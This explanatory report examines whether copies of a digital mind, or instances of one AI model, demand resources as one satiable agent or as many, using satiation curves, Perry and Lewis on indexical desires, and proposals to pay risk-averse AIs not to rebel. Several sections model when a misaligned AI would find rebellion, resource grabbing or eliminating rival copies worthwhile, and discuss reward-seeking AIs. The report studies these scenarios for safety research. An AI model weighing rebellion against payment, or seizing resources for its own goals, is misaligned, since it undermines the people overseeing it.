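# Whether copies of one mind count as one satiable agent or many

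## The question and what is needed to follow it

A computer can copy any program it runs, exactly and using very few resources. If minds can run as software, a computer could copy them too, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers have started to work out how that would affect ethics and the distribution of wealth. Some minds want only a limited share of the world's resources. One question is whether many copies of such a mind would together still want only a limited share, and the answer is less obvious than it looks.

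Suppose a software mind wants a modest estate, a house with one hectare of orchard, and will make no further claim on anybody once it has one. Its employer then copies it until there are a thousand. Every copy starts with the same memories and the same liking for orchards. Does the group want one estate or a thousand?

Either answer can be right, depending on what the mind wants. Suppose it has a thousand copies. If the mind wants somebody to look after a particular old orchard, one well-kept hectare satisfies all of them. But if each copy wants to live in a house of its own, satisfying them all takes a thousand houses, even though no copy wants more than the original mind did.

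### Copies, lineages and instances

A *copy* here means a mind that starts from the same saved state as another, with the same memories and goals. The definition doesn't single out one of them as the real one, and they may diverge later. A *lineage* is all the copies that descend from one original mind, including copies of copies. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) uses "copy clan" in nearly the same sense.

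Much of the literature is about human minds. An *emulation* is a hypothetical software model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a simulation of you that lives in a virtual world and reacts to its virtual hunger, weather and inbox just as you would. Such a person could run faster or slower than a human, and could copy themselves as easily as anyone now copies a file.

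An AI model's *weights* are the numbers that training has fixed, and an *instance* is one running use of those weights. A model holding ten thousand conversations at once has one set of weights and ten thousand instances. These instances are copies only in a loose sense, because each starts with its own instructions and sometimes its own stored memories, so they may begin with different goals. Two instances are copies in the full sense if they start with the same weights, instructions and memories.

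### Wants that run out and wants that do not

In a 2025 interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted resource-satiable values with insatiable ones. A wish to be warm in winter is satiable because a good coat and a stove fulfill it, and a tenth stove adds nothing. A collector's wish for as many paintings as possible is insatiable if each new painting is as welcome as the last.

Put more exactly, a *satiable* or *bounded* goal is one for which extra resources soon add almost nothing, and its opposite is an *unbounded* goal. Suppose that u(r) measures how fully a goal is met when it has r units of resources, with 0 for not at all and 1 for completely. A simple satiable goal has the curve

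u(r) = 1 − e^(−r/k),

where k sets the scale. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens out just under 1. The *satiation level*, S, is the amount of resources at which the goal reaches some stated degree of satisfaction, such as 99% of the maximum. For this curve S comes to about 4.6k at 99% and 6.9k at 99.9%, so near-perfection costs only half as much again.

Other bounded goals take more resources to satisfy. With the curve u(r) = r/(r + k), which also never passes 1, a mind needs 9k to reach 90%, 99k to reach 99% and 999k to reach 99.9%. A figure for S therefore means little unless the degree of satisfaction is stated. The word "soon" in the definition also matters, because a goal can have an upper limit and still require vast resources, as with a wish for one replica of Rome on every planet in the galaxy. At the other extreme, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing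 the World with Digital Minds* that engineers could build a mind whose only preference is that a particular red button gets pressed at least once. Its satiation level is the amount of resources needed for one press.

Risk aversion is a weaker property than satiability and poor evidence of it, though the two look similar and writers sometimes confuse them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit is worth less to them than the one before. For example, a mind whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its money would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, though the gamble is worth $50 on average. The square root of 40 is about 6.3, while half the square root of 100 is only 5. But the square root never levels off, so this mind would still want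 more money however much it had.

### Why the answer matters

Satiable minds are easy to share resources with. Shulman and Bostrom compare ways of dividing astronomical future wealth between humans and digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently. By ordinary human standards, giving humans 0.01% and the digital minds the rest might be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because most human wants would be met long before the resources ran out. If lineages of copies are satiable too, a civilization made up of them may have little reason to gather distant resources, and others should be able to strike bargains with it by offering relatively little.

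If every copy adds to demand, total demand can keep growing even when each mind wants little. Copying is fast, and Shulman and Bostrom expect digital populations to grow for as long as new minds can earn enough to pay for their hardware. Wages would eventually fall to the level that barely keeps a mind running, the outcome that Thomas Malthus feared for human beings. Anyone who had promised each mind a basic income would then face claims that are, in their words, "effectively insatiable". In the orchard example, the mind's employer made the copies, and the mind had not asked for them.

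*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the most detailed estimate of how many minds this might involve. It counts AI systems that show enough of certain observable traits, such as consistent goals, a stable personality and an ability to learn, but it does not include consciousness among those traits. Shiller guessed at the demand for each possible use, from virtual friends to research workers, and added up the results. The middle estimate for 2050 is 1.34 billion digital minds. The mean is much higher, at 12.1 billion, because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers of AI workers, researchers and inhabitants of simulations. The upper figure of 91.3 billion is generous because it assumes that every use reaches its own upper limit at once.

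A second method starts from the computing power that the world's chips may supply. On middling assumptions, it gives between about 3 million and 20 billion minds active at one time in 2050. The work's abstract gives hundreds of millions by 2050, but its conclusion gives a range from nearly none to billions. It is safest to treat these numbers as rough orders of magnitude.

These figures are enough to show what is at stake in the orchard. 1.34 billion minds need only one hectare if they are content to share it, but 13.4 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Antarctica, if each wants its own. Separate hectares would take about six times all the land on Earth at the upper figure. Virtual estates would take far less room, but the ratio between the two totals would be the same.

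Shiller's figures do not show how many lineages there would be. If one model on one cluster of chips keeps up a hundred virtual friendships, Shiller counts a hundred friends, as their users would. A billion digital minds could therefore be a billion instances of a handful of models. Whether those instances would have a handful of wants between them or a billion is the same question as in the orchard case.

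Over longer periods the gap widens. *Superintelligence 8*, an online commentary on a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, estimates that a spacefaring civilization could use resources equivalent to at least 10^85 computing operations, or 10^58 emulated human lives. A population starting from one mind would pass that number of lives after 193 doublings. Limiting what each mind wants would not slow this growth, though the speed of light would slow it long before then, because distant matter takes time to reach. Karnofsky suggests that a population explosion among digital people could push them out of the solar system in search of energy and metal for more computers. Bostrom and Shulman also expect growing digital populations to make unclaimed resources in space much more important, and warn that a society with access to them could soon dwarf one without.

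Satiable minds would not necessarily form a civilization that stays at home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on why humanity sees no sign of alien civilizations, argues that a general refusal to expand is a strong assumption. Even if most civilizations decline to expand, the paper argues, a few may value scientific observation or a backup of themselves elsewhere, and a single old one could seed a large region over millions of years. Such expansion might use little energy and touch little matter. Satiability removes one large motive for taking as much as possible, but a satiable lineage might still send out probes for safety, and even if most lineages are satiable, some may not be.

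People who write about bargaining with AI systems have to assume some answer to this question, whether or not they discuss it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a division of resources between humanity and the population of AI systems, including copies and variants of the same model. Most of its results treat that population as one party with one share, although one part of the analysis lets the variants differ. This simplification works well if all the copies want the same orchard looked after, but badly if each wants its own, because the share that would satisfy them then depends on how many there are. The same problem affects Forethought's proposal, part of which is that people could pay risk-averse AIs not to rebel, even ones with goals their makers never intended. A modest payment to one mind is a bargain, but if a million copies each expect that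 payment, the total is a million times larger.

### Persons, goals and amounts

Three questions about copies of a mind need to be kept separate: how many persons there are, how many goals there are, and how much it takes to satisfy those goals. Inferring that a thousand copies want a thousand times as much as one copy conflates them.

Theories of personal identity disagree about how many persons a thousand copies make. Shulman and Bostrom leave the question open in a footnote, allowing that an exact copy might be a new person or the original person running a second time. Either answer would leave open how much it takes to satisfy the copies. A single person in a thousand places may want a house in each, and a thousand separate persons may all want only that the same orchard be preserved.

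The number of goals can differ from the number of persons in either direction. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine twins who are both happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, so the law would do best to treat them as a single agent. Every copy of the estate-loving mind would say "I want an estate", but "I" would refer to a different copy each time, so the same wording can express different goals. By contrast, Bostrom and Shulman note that copying an AI whose goals are non-indexical, meaning that they contain no reference to "me" or "here", produces a population of identically motivated agents. The distinction is between a *shared-outcome goal*, which one state of the world satisfies for every copy at once, and a *self-regarding goal*, which is about the copy that holds it.

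The number of goals among the copies does not determine how many resources they want. One shared goal can require everything available, if the goal is to cover the galaxy in orchards. A thousand separate goals can require little, if each copy is happy with a house and trees in virtual reality; Shulman and Bostrom expect such goods to cost much less than physical ones. Each copy also needs computing power and energy merely to exist, and sharing does not remove that need. A thousand copies that share one orchard still need a thousand times the computing power of one copy. The demand of a lineage therefore always rises somewhat with its size, and for very large lineages, the resources needed to run the copies may make up most of the demand.

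This report first covers what the goal is and whose satisfaction it concerns. It then covers the sum for the whole lineage, and how theories of personal identity and doubts about exact duplicates affect that sum. The later sections discuss copies that grow apart, copies made for a single task, real cases, and how to divide resources while the number of agents is still uncertain.

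## Finding out whose satisfaction the goal concerns

Before counting copies, it helps to ask what would satisfy the goal, and whether that is the same for every copy. "That this theorem be proved" describes one event. If a thousand copies want it and one of them finds a proof, or a stranger does, all thousand have what they wanted. "That I live comfortably", like "I want an estate", is a different goal for each copy. Every copy would state it in the same words, but copy 7's comfort doesn't satisfy copy 8's goal.

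### What "I" adds to a goal

Philosophers studied this effect of the word "I" well before copied minds became a practical concern. The best-known example is in Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, until Perry realized that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he formed a belief he would have expressed as "I am making a mess".

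No name or description can replace that "I". The belief that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". Words like "I", "here" and "now" are called indexicals, and what they refer to depends on who says them, where and when. Perry called this "I" essential because his behaviour can't be explained without it.

His solution was to separate the state a believer is in from what the believer believes. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, which leads each of them to look in a cart. But each has a belief about a different shopper, so some of the beliefs may be true while others are false. Copies are an extreme case. At the moment of copying, all their mental states match, but each copy's thoughts about itself are about a different mind.

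Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extended the point to desire. He treated a desire as a relation between a subject and a property that the subject wants to have, such as being "healthy, wealthy, and wise". Some properties belong either to everyone in a world or to no one in it, such as living in a world where somebody has proved the theorem. Others, such as wealth, can belong to some inhabitants and not to others. Lewis compared a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who would like to live in a better part of town. If each were copied a thousand times, the crusaders would all welcome the same improvement, but every snob would need a separate home in a better part of town.

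Another of his examples shows how easy it is to overlook the self-regarding part of a goal. Two gods know every fact about their world and want it to be exactly as it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of them he is, and neither much cares. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than before, but he would not want any new fact about the world to be true. A complete list of what a mind wants to be true of the world can therefore omit something the mind wants for itself.

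Lewis also described a more formal version, which he found in the work of the philosopher W. V. Quine. It replaces possible worlds with pairs (w, i) of a world w and one of its inhabitants i. Let G be the set of pairs in which copy i has what it wants. With a shared-outcome goal, G contains the pairs for either all the copies or none of them in every world. With a self-regarding goal, there are some worlds where G contains the pairs for some copies but not others. Satisfying a lineage of n copies requires a world w for which (w, 1), (w, 2), … (w, n) are all in G. Such a world may take few or many resources to bring about, or it may not exist.

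Perry and Lewis would count the goals differently. On Lewis's account, a thousand copies who each want to live comfortably all desire the same property, that of living comfortably. On Perry's, they are in the same mental state, but each wants a different thing, so there are a thousand things wanted. Lewis thought Perry's scheme worked as well as his own but was more complicated. Either way, satisfying the copies takes a thousand comfortable lives, so we can estimate the resources needed without choosing between the two accounts.

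It also doesn't depend on whether Perry was right about "I". Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2013 that the whole topic is an illusion. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls Perry's answer to them devastating, and in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that there are essential indexicals, at least in his original sense. But even if "I" has no special role in explaining what people do, copy 7's comfort and copy 8's comfort are still two states of affairs, and someone has to provide both.

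### Testing for indifference

One way to classify a goal is to let a copy choose whether it or another copy receives a benefit. If the copy is indifferent, the goal is not about that copy in particular. If it prefers to receive the benefit itself, the goal is at least partly self-regarding.

The benefit has to be what the copy ultimately wants, not just a means to it. A copy that only wants the theorem proved may still ask to be the one given the computer time, because it is halfway through a promising proof.

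A copy can be indifferent to which copy gets a benefit and still want every copy to have it. Suppose a copy cares about every other copy's comfort exactly as much as its own. It will not mind who gets the first house, but it will keep wanting houses until every copy has one. So the test needs a second question: once one copy has the benefit, would that copy see any further gain in a second copy getting it too? The answer is no for the theorem, since a second proof adds nothing, but yes for this copy's houses. Many copies would probably care about the others' comfort, but less than about their own.

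It also matters when one asks. A comment in *Where do selfish values come from?*, an online discussion started by the researcher Wei Dai, describes an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that this copy will choose the two units, because both copies are its own future. But the copy is an egoist too, and takes the one unit for itself. Its goal is still "my pleasure", but "my" now refers to only one of the copies. What a mind promises on behalf of its future copies is therefore weak evidence of what they will want, so it is best to give the test to the copies themselves.

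### Four goals

The table applies the test to four goals.

| Goal | Does a copy mind which copy benefits? | What would satisfy all n copies? |
|---|---|---|
| A proved theorem | No | One proof |
| Comfort | Yes | n comfortable lives |
| A preserved archive | No | One archive, for as long as it is to last |
| Being the highest-ranked copy | Yes | Nothing, if n is more than 1 |

The theorem is the simplest case, because the demand ends with the proof. But a small change would move the goal to another row. If each copy wants to be the first to prove the theorem, the goal is about rank, and only one copy can succeed.

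Comfort, like the separate estates in the orchard example, costs n times as much for n copies as for one.

An archive costs the same to preserve whether one copy cares about it or a million do, although the cost continues for as long as the archive is to last. Perfect safety is impossible. Suppose each storage site has a 1% chance of losing everything it holds in a given century, and the sites fail independently. The archive then has a 99% chance of surviving the century with one site, 99.99% with two, and 99.9999% with three. A fourth site would raise that chance by less than one in a million. So the goal has a satiation level for any stated degree of safety, and that level doesn't depend on the number of copies. It would depend on their number if each copy wanted the archive in its own possession.

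If each copy wants to be the highest-ranked copy, no world with two or more copies satisfies them all, because at most one can rank above all the others. Giving every copy ten times the resources leaves the order unchanged. Out of a thousand copies, at least 999 will be disappointed however many resources they have, although each wants only one thing and would have it without using any resources if it were the only copy. Where wealth or computing power decides the ranking, each copy also has a reason to try to get more than the rest, so the lineage could use up any amount of resources without satisfying one more copy.

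The ways around this change either the goal or the number of copies. If a tie for first place counts, equal scores will satisfy everyone. The copies could take turns at the top, or each could lead a different ranking, such as one for chess and another for gardening, if that is all they want. A simulation in which every copy appears to be first would work only if the copies want to feel superior rather than be superior. A copy could also get what it wants by eliminating the others, so it is dangerous to copy an agent with this goal. If each copy wants its whole lineage to rank above other lineages, the copies have a shared-outcome goal, but two lineages that both have this goal face the same problem.

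### High scores and stored weights

A similar division matters for AI systems. Mallen drew it in 2026 in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Mallen argues that developers should consider satisfying AIs' preferences, even unintended ones, when this takes few resources, as long as the developers don't catch the AIs behaving dangerously.

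To find the right payment, developers would give an AI a real task and a choice between a guaranteed payment and, for example, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent, then repeat this with other tasks. The method works if each task can satisfy the preference separately, as when an AI wants a high score on its current task, but not if the preference extends across contexts, as with a wish to have its weights stored permanently. Developers will either store the weights or not, so they cannot honestly offer storage in one experiment and withhold it in the next.

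Mallen makes the distinction because of these experiments, but it matters just as much for the cost of satisfying the AIs. Each new run of a score-seeking AI is a new claim. These claims may be cheap to satisfy, since recording a top score costs almost nothing, and even a billion of them could be affordable. But some AIs might want actual reinforcement, in which developers use the reward to compute a change to the weights, even if they never deploy the changed version. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* estimates in a footnote that doing this for every output would add about 70% to the cost of running the model.

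By contrast, storing one set of weights satisfies every run of the model, past and future. The cost grows with the length of storage but not with the number of runs. Another of the essay's footnotes suggests changing the weights slightly for each task, so that each task has its own set to store. That would make honest experiments possible, but it would also turn a shared-outcome goal into a self-regarding one, and a million tasks would require storing a million sets of weights.

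An AI's idea of itself can also change which category it belongs to. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) compares an AI that wants reward only in its current training episode with one that wants it for a wider "self", such as every model with the same weights. The second AI may not care which instance receives a reward, so it would pass the test of indifference. But one reward would not satisfy it, because each further run is another chance of reward. Its demand grows with the number of runs, just as the generous copy's demand for houses grows with the number of copies.

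For near-future AIs that pursue reward for its own sake, the post tentatively gives a 55% chance to the narrow idea of the self and 45% to the wider one. Training text tends to refer to an AI model in the singular, by name, which may encourage the wider idea. Training in which instances work together but receive separate scores would favour the narrow one. These odds are informed guesses, but they are close enough to even that an estimate should allow for both.

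*The Artificial Self* argues that an AI can identify with a persona or a family of models, and could then regard the replacement of its weights as something like growing older. In its experiments, telling an AI to adopt a different scale of identity could change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. An AI's goal of continuing might therefore require preserving one stored file, creating a successor with the same character, or keeping every conversation open.

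Asking the AI may not be enough. Redwood Research tried a version of the payment procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, offering a $50 donation to charity. In one of two conversations the model reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it denied having preferences of this kind. Two conversations are weak evidence, but if an AI denies having such preferences, an estimator can't classify them from its answers.

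### When one part of a goal never runs out

Few minds have only one goal, and in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a single insatiable goal makes the whole set insatiable. A diver who runs short of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen do not stockpile it. The same people would go on improving the world for a long time if they kept finding easy ways to do it, so their goals taken together are insatiable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many strange goals would be no different, because even if it could meet most of them with the output of one nuclear power plant, a single unsatisfied goal would be enough to make it want the rest of the universe.

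In symbols, suppose that a mind's satisfaction is

U = a·u(x) + b·v(y),

where x is what it spends on the bounded part of its goal, y is what it spends on the other part, and a and b are the weights of the two parts. When x reaches the satiation level, more of it adds almost nothing, and every further unit goes to y. This is true however small b is. If resources are free for the taking, then, Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and the weight of the unsatiated part makes no difference.

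The weight does matter when taking resources is risky. Let a be 0.9 and b be 0.1, and let v run from 0 to 1, where 1 means getting everything within reach. If people satisfy the bounded part and give the mind nothing more, its satisfaction is 0.9. If a rebellion would bring it 1 by succeeding and 0 by failing, rebelling is attractive only when the chance of success is above 90%. With the weights reversed, a chance above 10% would be enough.

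Redwood Research discusses nearly the same mixture, an AI whose motives are 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the first part, ambition is essentially the only motive the AI has left to act on, so even a small ambitious part can determine what it tries to do. But the AI would take fewer risks than a purely ambitious one, because it would be much more afraid of being caught and losing the rewards that satisfy it.

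This reassurance depends on v having a ceiling. If v instead rose by 1 with every unit of resources, without limit, and a successful rebellion would bring in a million units, success would be worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 1,000,000, or about 100,000. Rebellion would then be attractive if its chance of success were more than about 1 in 111,000. Calling such a mind "10% ambitious" therefore means little without also saying how much it could win.

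Yudkowsky and Soares do not distinguish between these cases because they think one "not-perfectly-satisfied preference" is enough. But a mind whose only goal is 99.9% satisfied can gain at most another 0.1%. If failure would leave it with nothing, it should refuse any gamble with less than a 99.9% chance of success.

They also describe two ways in which a goal that looks modest could use up all available resources. An AI may never be certain that it has succeeded, and may keep using resources to become a little surer. Or it may want to protect something until the end of time, and gather matter for defences against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could keep checking the paint and fortifying the garage. In both cases the AI is trying to raise a probability, which cannot go above 1, and as with the fourth storage site, each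 precaution tends to add less than the one before. Such an AI might well fill a galaxy with guards if nobody opposed it, but it would have little reason to start a dangerous war over the last fraction of a percent. It would have more reason to fight if it thought humanity was the main danger to its car, because removing a large threat is worth a large risk.

It also matters what the unsatiated part is about. An endless desire for paintings takes matter and space that others could use, but a mind might have an endless desire to leave as much of the universe as possible untouched, and so compete little for resources. The insatiable human wish in the oxygen example is to make the world better, which gives anyone who has it a reason to care what happens to others. The danger comes from a mind that can always use more of what people need and doesn't care if they lose it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare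 this with the chimpanzees, whose habitat humans destroy mostly for land and wood, seldom out of malice.

Trade can help too, because a mind that still wants something has a reason to make a deal. In the example where v has a ceiling, people could offer the mind enough to bring v to one half. Peace would then be worth 0.95 instead of 0.9, and the mind would need more than a 95% chance of success to prefer rebellion. Forethought's proposal to pay risk-averse AIs not to rebel relies on a similar comparison. An AI that doesn't care where its resources are might accept distant galaxies and leave the Earth to people.

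Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a sufficiently powerful AI would not have to choose, because it could take both the galaxies and the Earth. Its expansion would begin on Earth, and it might fear that humans would build a rival. This reply is good if the AI is almost sure to win, but weaker otherwise. They add that even a fully satisfiable AI might want a whole solar system, or might make the Earth uninhabitable while getting one.

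*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* calls the sum of satisfied and unsatisfied preferences a simplification of a deeper claim, which is that planning that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than planning that pushes a little and then stops. The paper predicts that training a capable AI to be easily satisfied would change it only superficially, and that even a lazy mind might build a harder-working one to do its work. This is a forecast about what kinds of minds training will produce, so the arithmetic above does not refute it. If the forecast is right, an AI that tests as satiable today may not stay that way.

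A mixed goal can also combine shared-outcome and self-regarding parts, so each part needs its own classification. Suppose a mind wants a comfortable home, a preserved archive and as many paintings as possible, and its employer makes a million copies of it. The copies need a million homes but only one archive. If they simply want the paintings to exist, they all share the same limitless wish, and copying hasn't added to it. They can pursue it together, and an outsider could satisfy all of them a little more with a single gift of paintings. If each copy wants to own the paintings, every painting one copy gets is lost to the others, and the outsider has to deal with each copy separately.

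## Adding up what many copies demand

To estimate what a lineage wants, it is easiest to begin with one copy and work out how much would nearly satisfy it. Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs supplies a convenient example, a mind whose satisfaction depends on its wealth w, in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), with α = 0.01.

This is the first bounded curve from the start of the report, with k equal to 1/α, or $100. Wealth here includes the present value of future payments, so a promised wage counts. The mind is 99% satisfied at a wealth of S = $100 × ln 100, or about $461, which is its satiation level. Dividing α by ten would multiply S by ten.

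No current model is known to behave like this when the stakes are high. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured several models' risk premiums, the share of a gamble's average value that they would give up for certainty. The premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from zero to about 8% for GPT 5.6 Sol. The example mind would also give up about 5% on a coin flip for $20, but it would accept a certain $70 instead of a coin flip for $20 million.

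Training could bring models closer to the example. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that teaching a model a character can make it more risk-averse in situations unlike its training, at least for models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. It left open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for people to buy the models' cooperation. Forethought reports that in early experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. The dollar figures below therefore apply to a mind that people might one day build.

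### The price of one mind's cooperation

Suppose an AI with this curve is considering rebellion. It thinks it has a 50% chance of success, which would bring it a vast fortune, and that failure would leave it with nothing. Since u never passes 1, the fortune is worth almost exactly 1 however large it is, and rebelling is worth 0.5. People offer the AI x dollars to cooperate, but it sees only a 51% chance that they will pay. Cooperating is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is more than 0.5 if

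x > 100 × ln(0.51/0.01) ≈ $393.18.

Forethought gives the answer as about $394. In general, if P is the AI's confidence that people will pay and R is its confidence that a rebellion would succeed, the offer has to exceed

(1/α) × ln(P/(P − R)).

The offer stays small unless P and R are nearly equal. With R at 50%, it is about $81 if P is 90%, and only $852 if P is 50.01%. If P is no higher than R, no offer is large enough.

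The $394 is less than S because this bargain needs only 98% satisfaction. Under Redwood Research's rule for the 99% case, the AI should not rebel unless its chance of success is more than 0.99 times its confidence that developers will keep their word. If that confidence is 51%, the threshold is 50.5%.

An AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year will accept a wage of $39.40 a year, or about 10 cents a day, in place of a lump sum of $394. If it produces 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, it produces 8.6 million a day, so the wage comes to about 1.2 cents per million tokens. Forethought estimates that this is roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charged for their best models in 2026.

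A higher α would make the mind even cheaper, but it would also create a different problem. With α = 1, S would be less than $5, and the AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to cooperating for a 51% chance of $394, whereas the example mind would cooperate.

### A million instances

In a section called "Instances or weights?", Forethought asks how many of a model's instances need the wage. At one extreme, *equal caring*, an instance is indifferent between getting $5 itself and another instance with the same weights getting it. At the other, *zero caring*, it places no value on another instance getting the $5.

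Under equal caring, 10 cents a day satisfies all of a million instances. Under zero caring, each needs its own 10 cents, for a total of $100,000 a day, equivalent to a lump sum of $394 million. If every instance sells its work at the usual price, the wages still take only 0.1% of the income, which is partly why Forethought recommends paying every instance. The wages take a larger share of the income if most of the instances sit idle or do work that nobody pays for.

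The bill also depends on α. Forethought considers a much less risk-averse AI with an α of 0.000001, for which the offer is $3.94 million and the wage about $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks a day of superintelligent work would be worth much more than that. Under zero caring, though, a million such instances would need about $1 billion a day. Forethought suggests, among other things, offering such an AI a large payment for revealing that it is misaligned, and then running fewer copies of it.

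Under equal caring, a single wage can restrain a million instances only if a rebellion by any of them would end it. Suppose instance A gets the wage and instance B is thinking of rebelling. If A would keep its wage whatever B did, B would risk nothing it cares about, so even a poor chance of success would make rebellion worth trying.

### When copies care a little about one another

Forethought mentions intermediate cases but does not work them out, so the following calculation is this reference's own illustration. Suppose each copy counts a dollar that goes to another copy as c dollars of its own, where the caring weight c is between 0 and 1. If copy i has w_i dollars and the whole lineage has T, the copy feels as rich as if it had w_i + c(T − w_i). Satisfying the lineage means bringing this figure up to at least S for every copy. Adding the n conditions together gives T × (1 + c(n − 1))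 ≥ nS, so the least total that satisfies all n copies is

T = nS / (1 + c(n − 1)).

Sharing the money equally is enough to achieve this. The table gives the totals for the example mind, with S at $461.

| Caring weight c | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies | Most it can ever be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $461,000 | $461 million | No limit |
| 0.001 | $230,000 | $460,000 | $461,000 |
| 0.01 | $41,900 | $46,000 | $46,100 |
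| 0.1 | $4,560 | $4,610 | $4,610 |
| 1 | $461 | $461 | $461 |

For any c above 0, the total never exceeds S/c, because if one copy receives S/c, each of the others values that money at c × S/c, which is S. A lineage whose members care about one another even slightly is therefore satiable as a whole, whatever its size. The limit may still be high, such as $461 million if c is one in a million.

The same formula works for wages, as long as people would pay either all the instances or none, and any rebellion would forfeit everyone's pay. With c at 0.01, a million instances would need about $11 a day in total, compared with 10 cents under equal caring and $100,000 under zero caring.

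A small experiment could easily miss this levelling off. Ten copies with c = 0.01 need $4,220, and ten copies that don't care about one another need $4,610, a difference of 8% that would be hard to detect in noisy behaviour. For a million copies, the totals differ by a factor of 10,000. The levelling off becomes obvious only when the number of copies approaches 1/c, which here is 100. Measuring c directly, by asking how much a copy would give up so that another could have a dollar, is therefore a better way to predict the demand of a large lineage than extrapolating from the cost of satisfying a few copies. The formula also assumes that c stays constant. If copies care less about one another as they grow apart, the total will rise back towards nS.

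### Wanting every copy to be satisfied

In the formula above, each copy treats the others' money as partly its own, which can be called pooled caring. A copy might instead want each of the others to be satisfied separately, like the generous copy in the previous section that went on wanting houses until everyone had one. Its overall satisfaction is then

U_i = u(w_i) + c × (the sum of u(w_j) over all the other copies),

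and the most this can be is 1 + c(n − 1). Suppose every copy is to reach 99% of that maximum. Adding the n conditions together, as before, shows that the average of u across the lineage must be at least 0.99. Because u flattens as wealth grows, the cheapest way to reach a given average is to give every copy the same amount, and that amount is S. The total is nS, and c has dropped out of the answer. A lineage of devoted siblings costs exactly as much to satisfy as a lineage of egoists.

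Forethought's question about the $5, like the test of indifference in the previous section, does not distinguish these two kinds of caring. A better test is to have a copy choose whether the $5 goes to a copy that already has $10,000 or to one that has nothing. A pooling copy with c = 1 will still be indifferent, but one that cares about each copy separately will strongly prefer to give it to the poor copy.

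Paying a single wage would fail badly if the copies care separately. If one copy in a million has its $394, each of the others gets about a millionth of what it wants, while a rebellion with a 50% chance of making them all rich would be worth half of what it wants. Forethought's result for equal caring therefore holds only if the copies pool.

When demands are separate, enough copies of a mind with modest wants can together demand everything. Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, imagined an AI that wants as many copies as possible of a particular genome, up to some limit. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the limit, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole. If reaching the limit takes the whole universe, it prefers the gamble. Suppose each mind in a lineage wants a trillionth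 of the universe for itself. A million of them want only a millionth of the universe in total, but a trillion want all of it. Each would still settle for a guaranteed trillionth, but giving that to all of them would leave nothing for anyone else.

### Running costs and how many copies to make

If running each copy also costs m over the period in question, the total demand of a lineage that pools is

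nS / (1 + c(n − 1)) + nm.

The first part, what the copies want beyond mere existence, levels off for any c above 0, while the second, their running costs, keeps growing with the number of copies. With c = 0.01 and m = $1, running costs overtake the first part at about 46,000 copies. A million copies cost $1 million to run, and their other wants add only $46,000.

So far n has been a given, as it is when an employer decides how many copies to make. A lineage that makes its own copies has to decide how many are worth their cost. Suppose the copies share the goal of proving a theorem, and each has an independent 1% chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, which is very close to 1 − e^(−0.01n). If success is worth V, the net benefit of n copies is

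V(1 − e^(−kn)) − mn,

with k = 0.01 in this example. One more copy adds about Vk × e^(−kn) to the expected benefit and m to the cost, so it pays to keep copying until the two are equal. The best number of copies is

n = ln(Vk/m) / k.

With V = 1,000 and m = 0.1 in the same units, the best number is about 460 copies, which together have a 99% chance of success. Doubling the value of the theorem adds only 69 more. If the theorem were worth a billion times as much, the best number would still be only about 2,500. If Vk is less than m, even the first copy is not worth making.

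If the goal were instead unbounded, each new copy might add 0.2 to the benefit no matter how many already existed. If each copy cost 0.1 to run, the lineage would keep copying until it ran out of resources or the price of computing power doubled.

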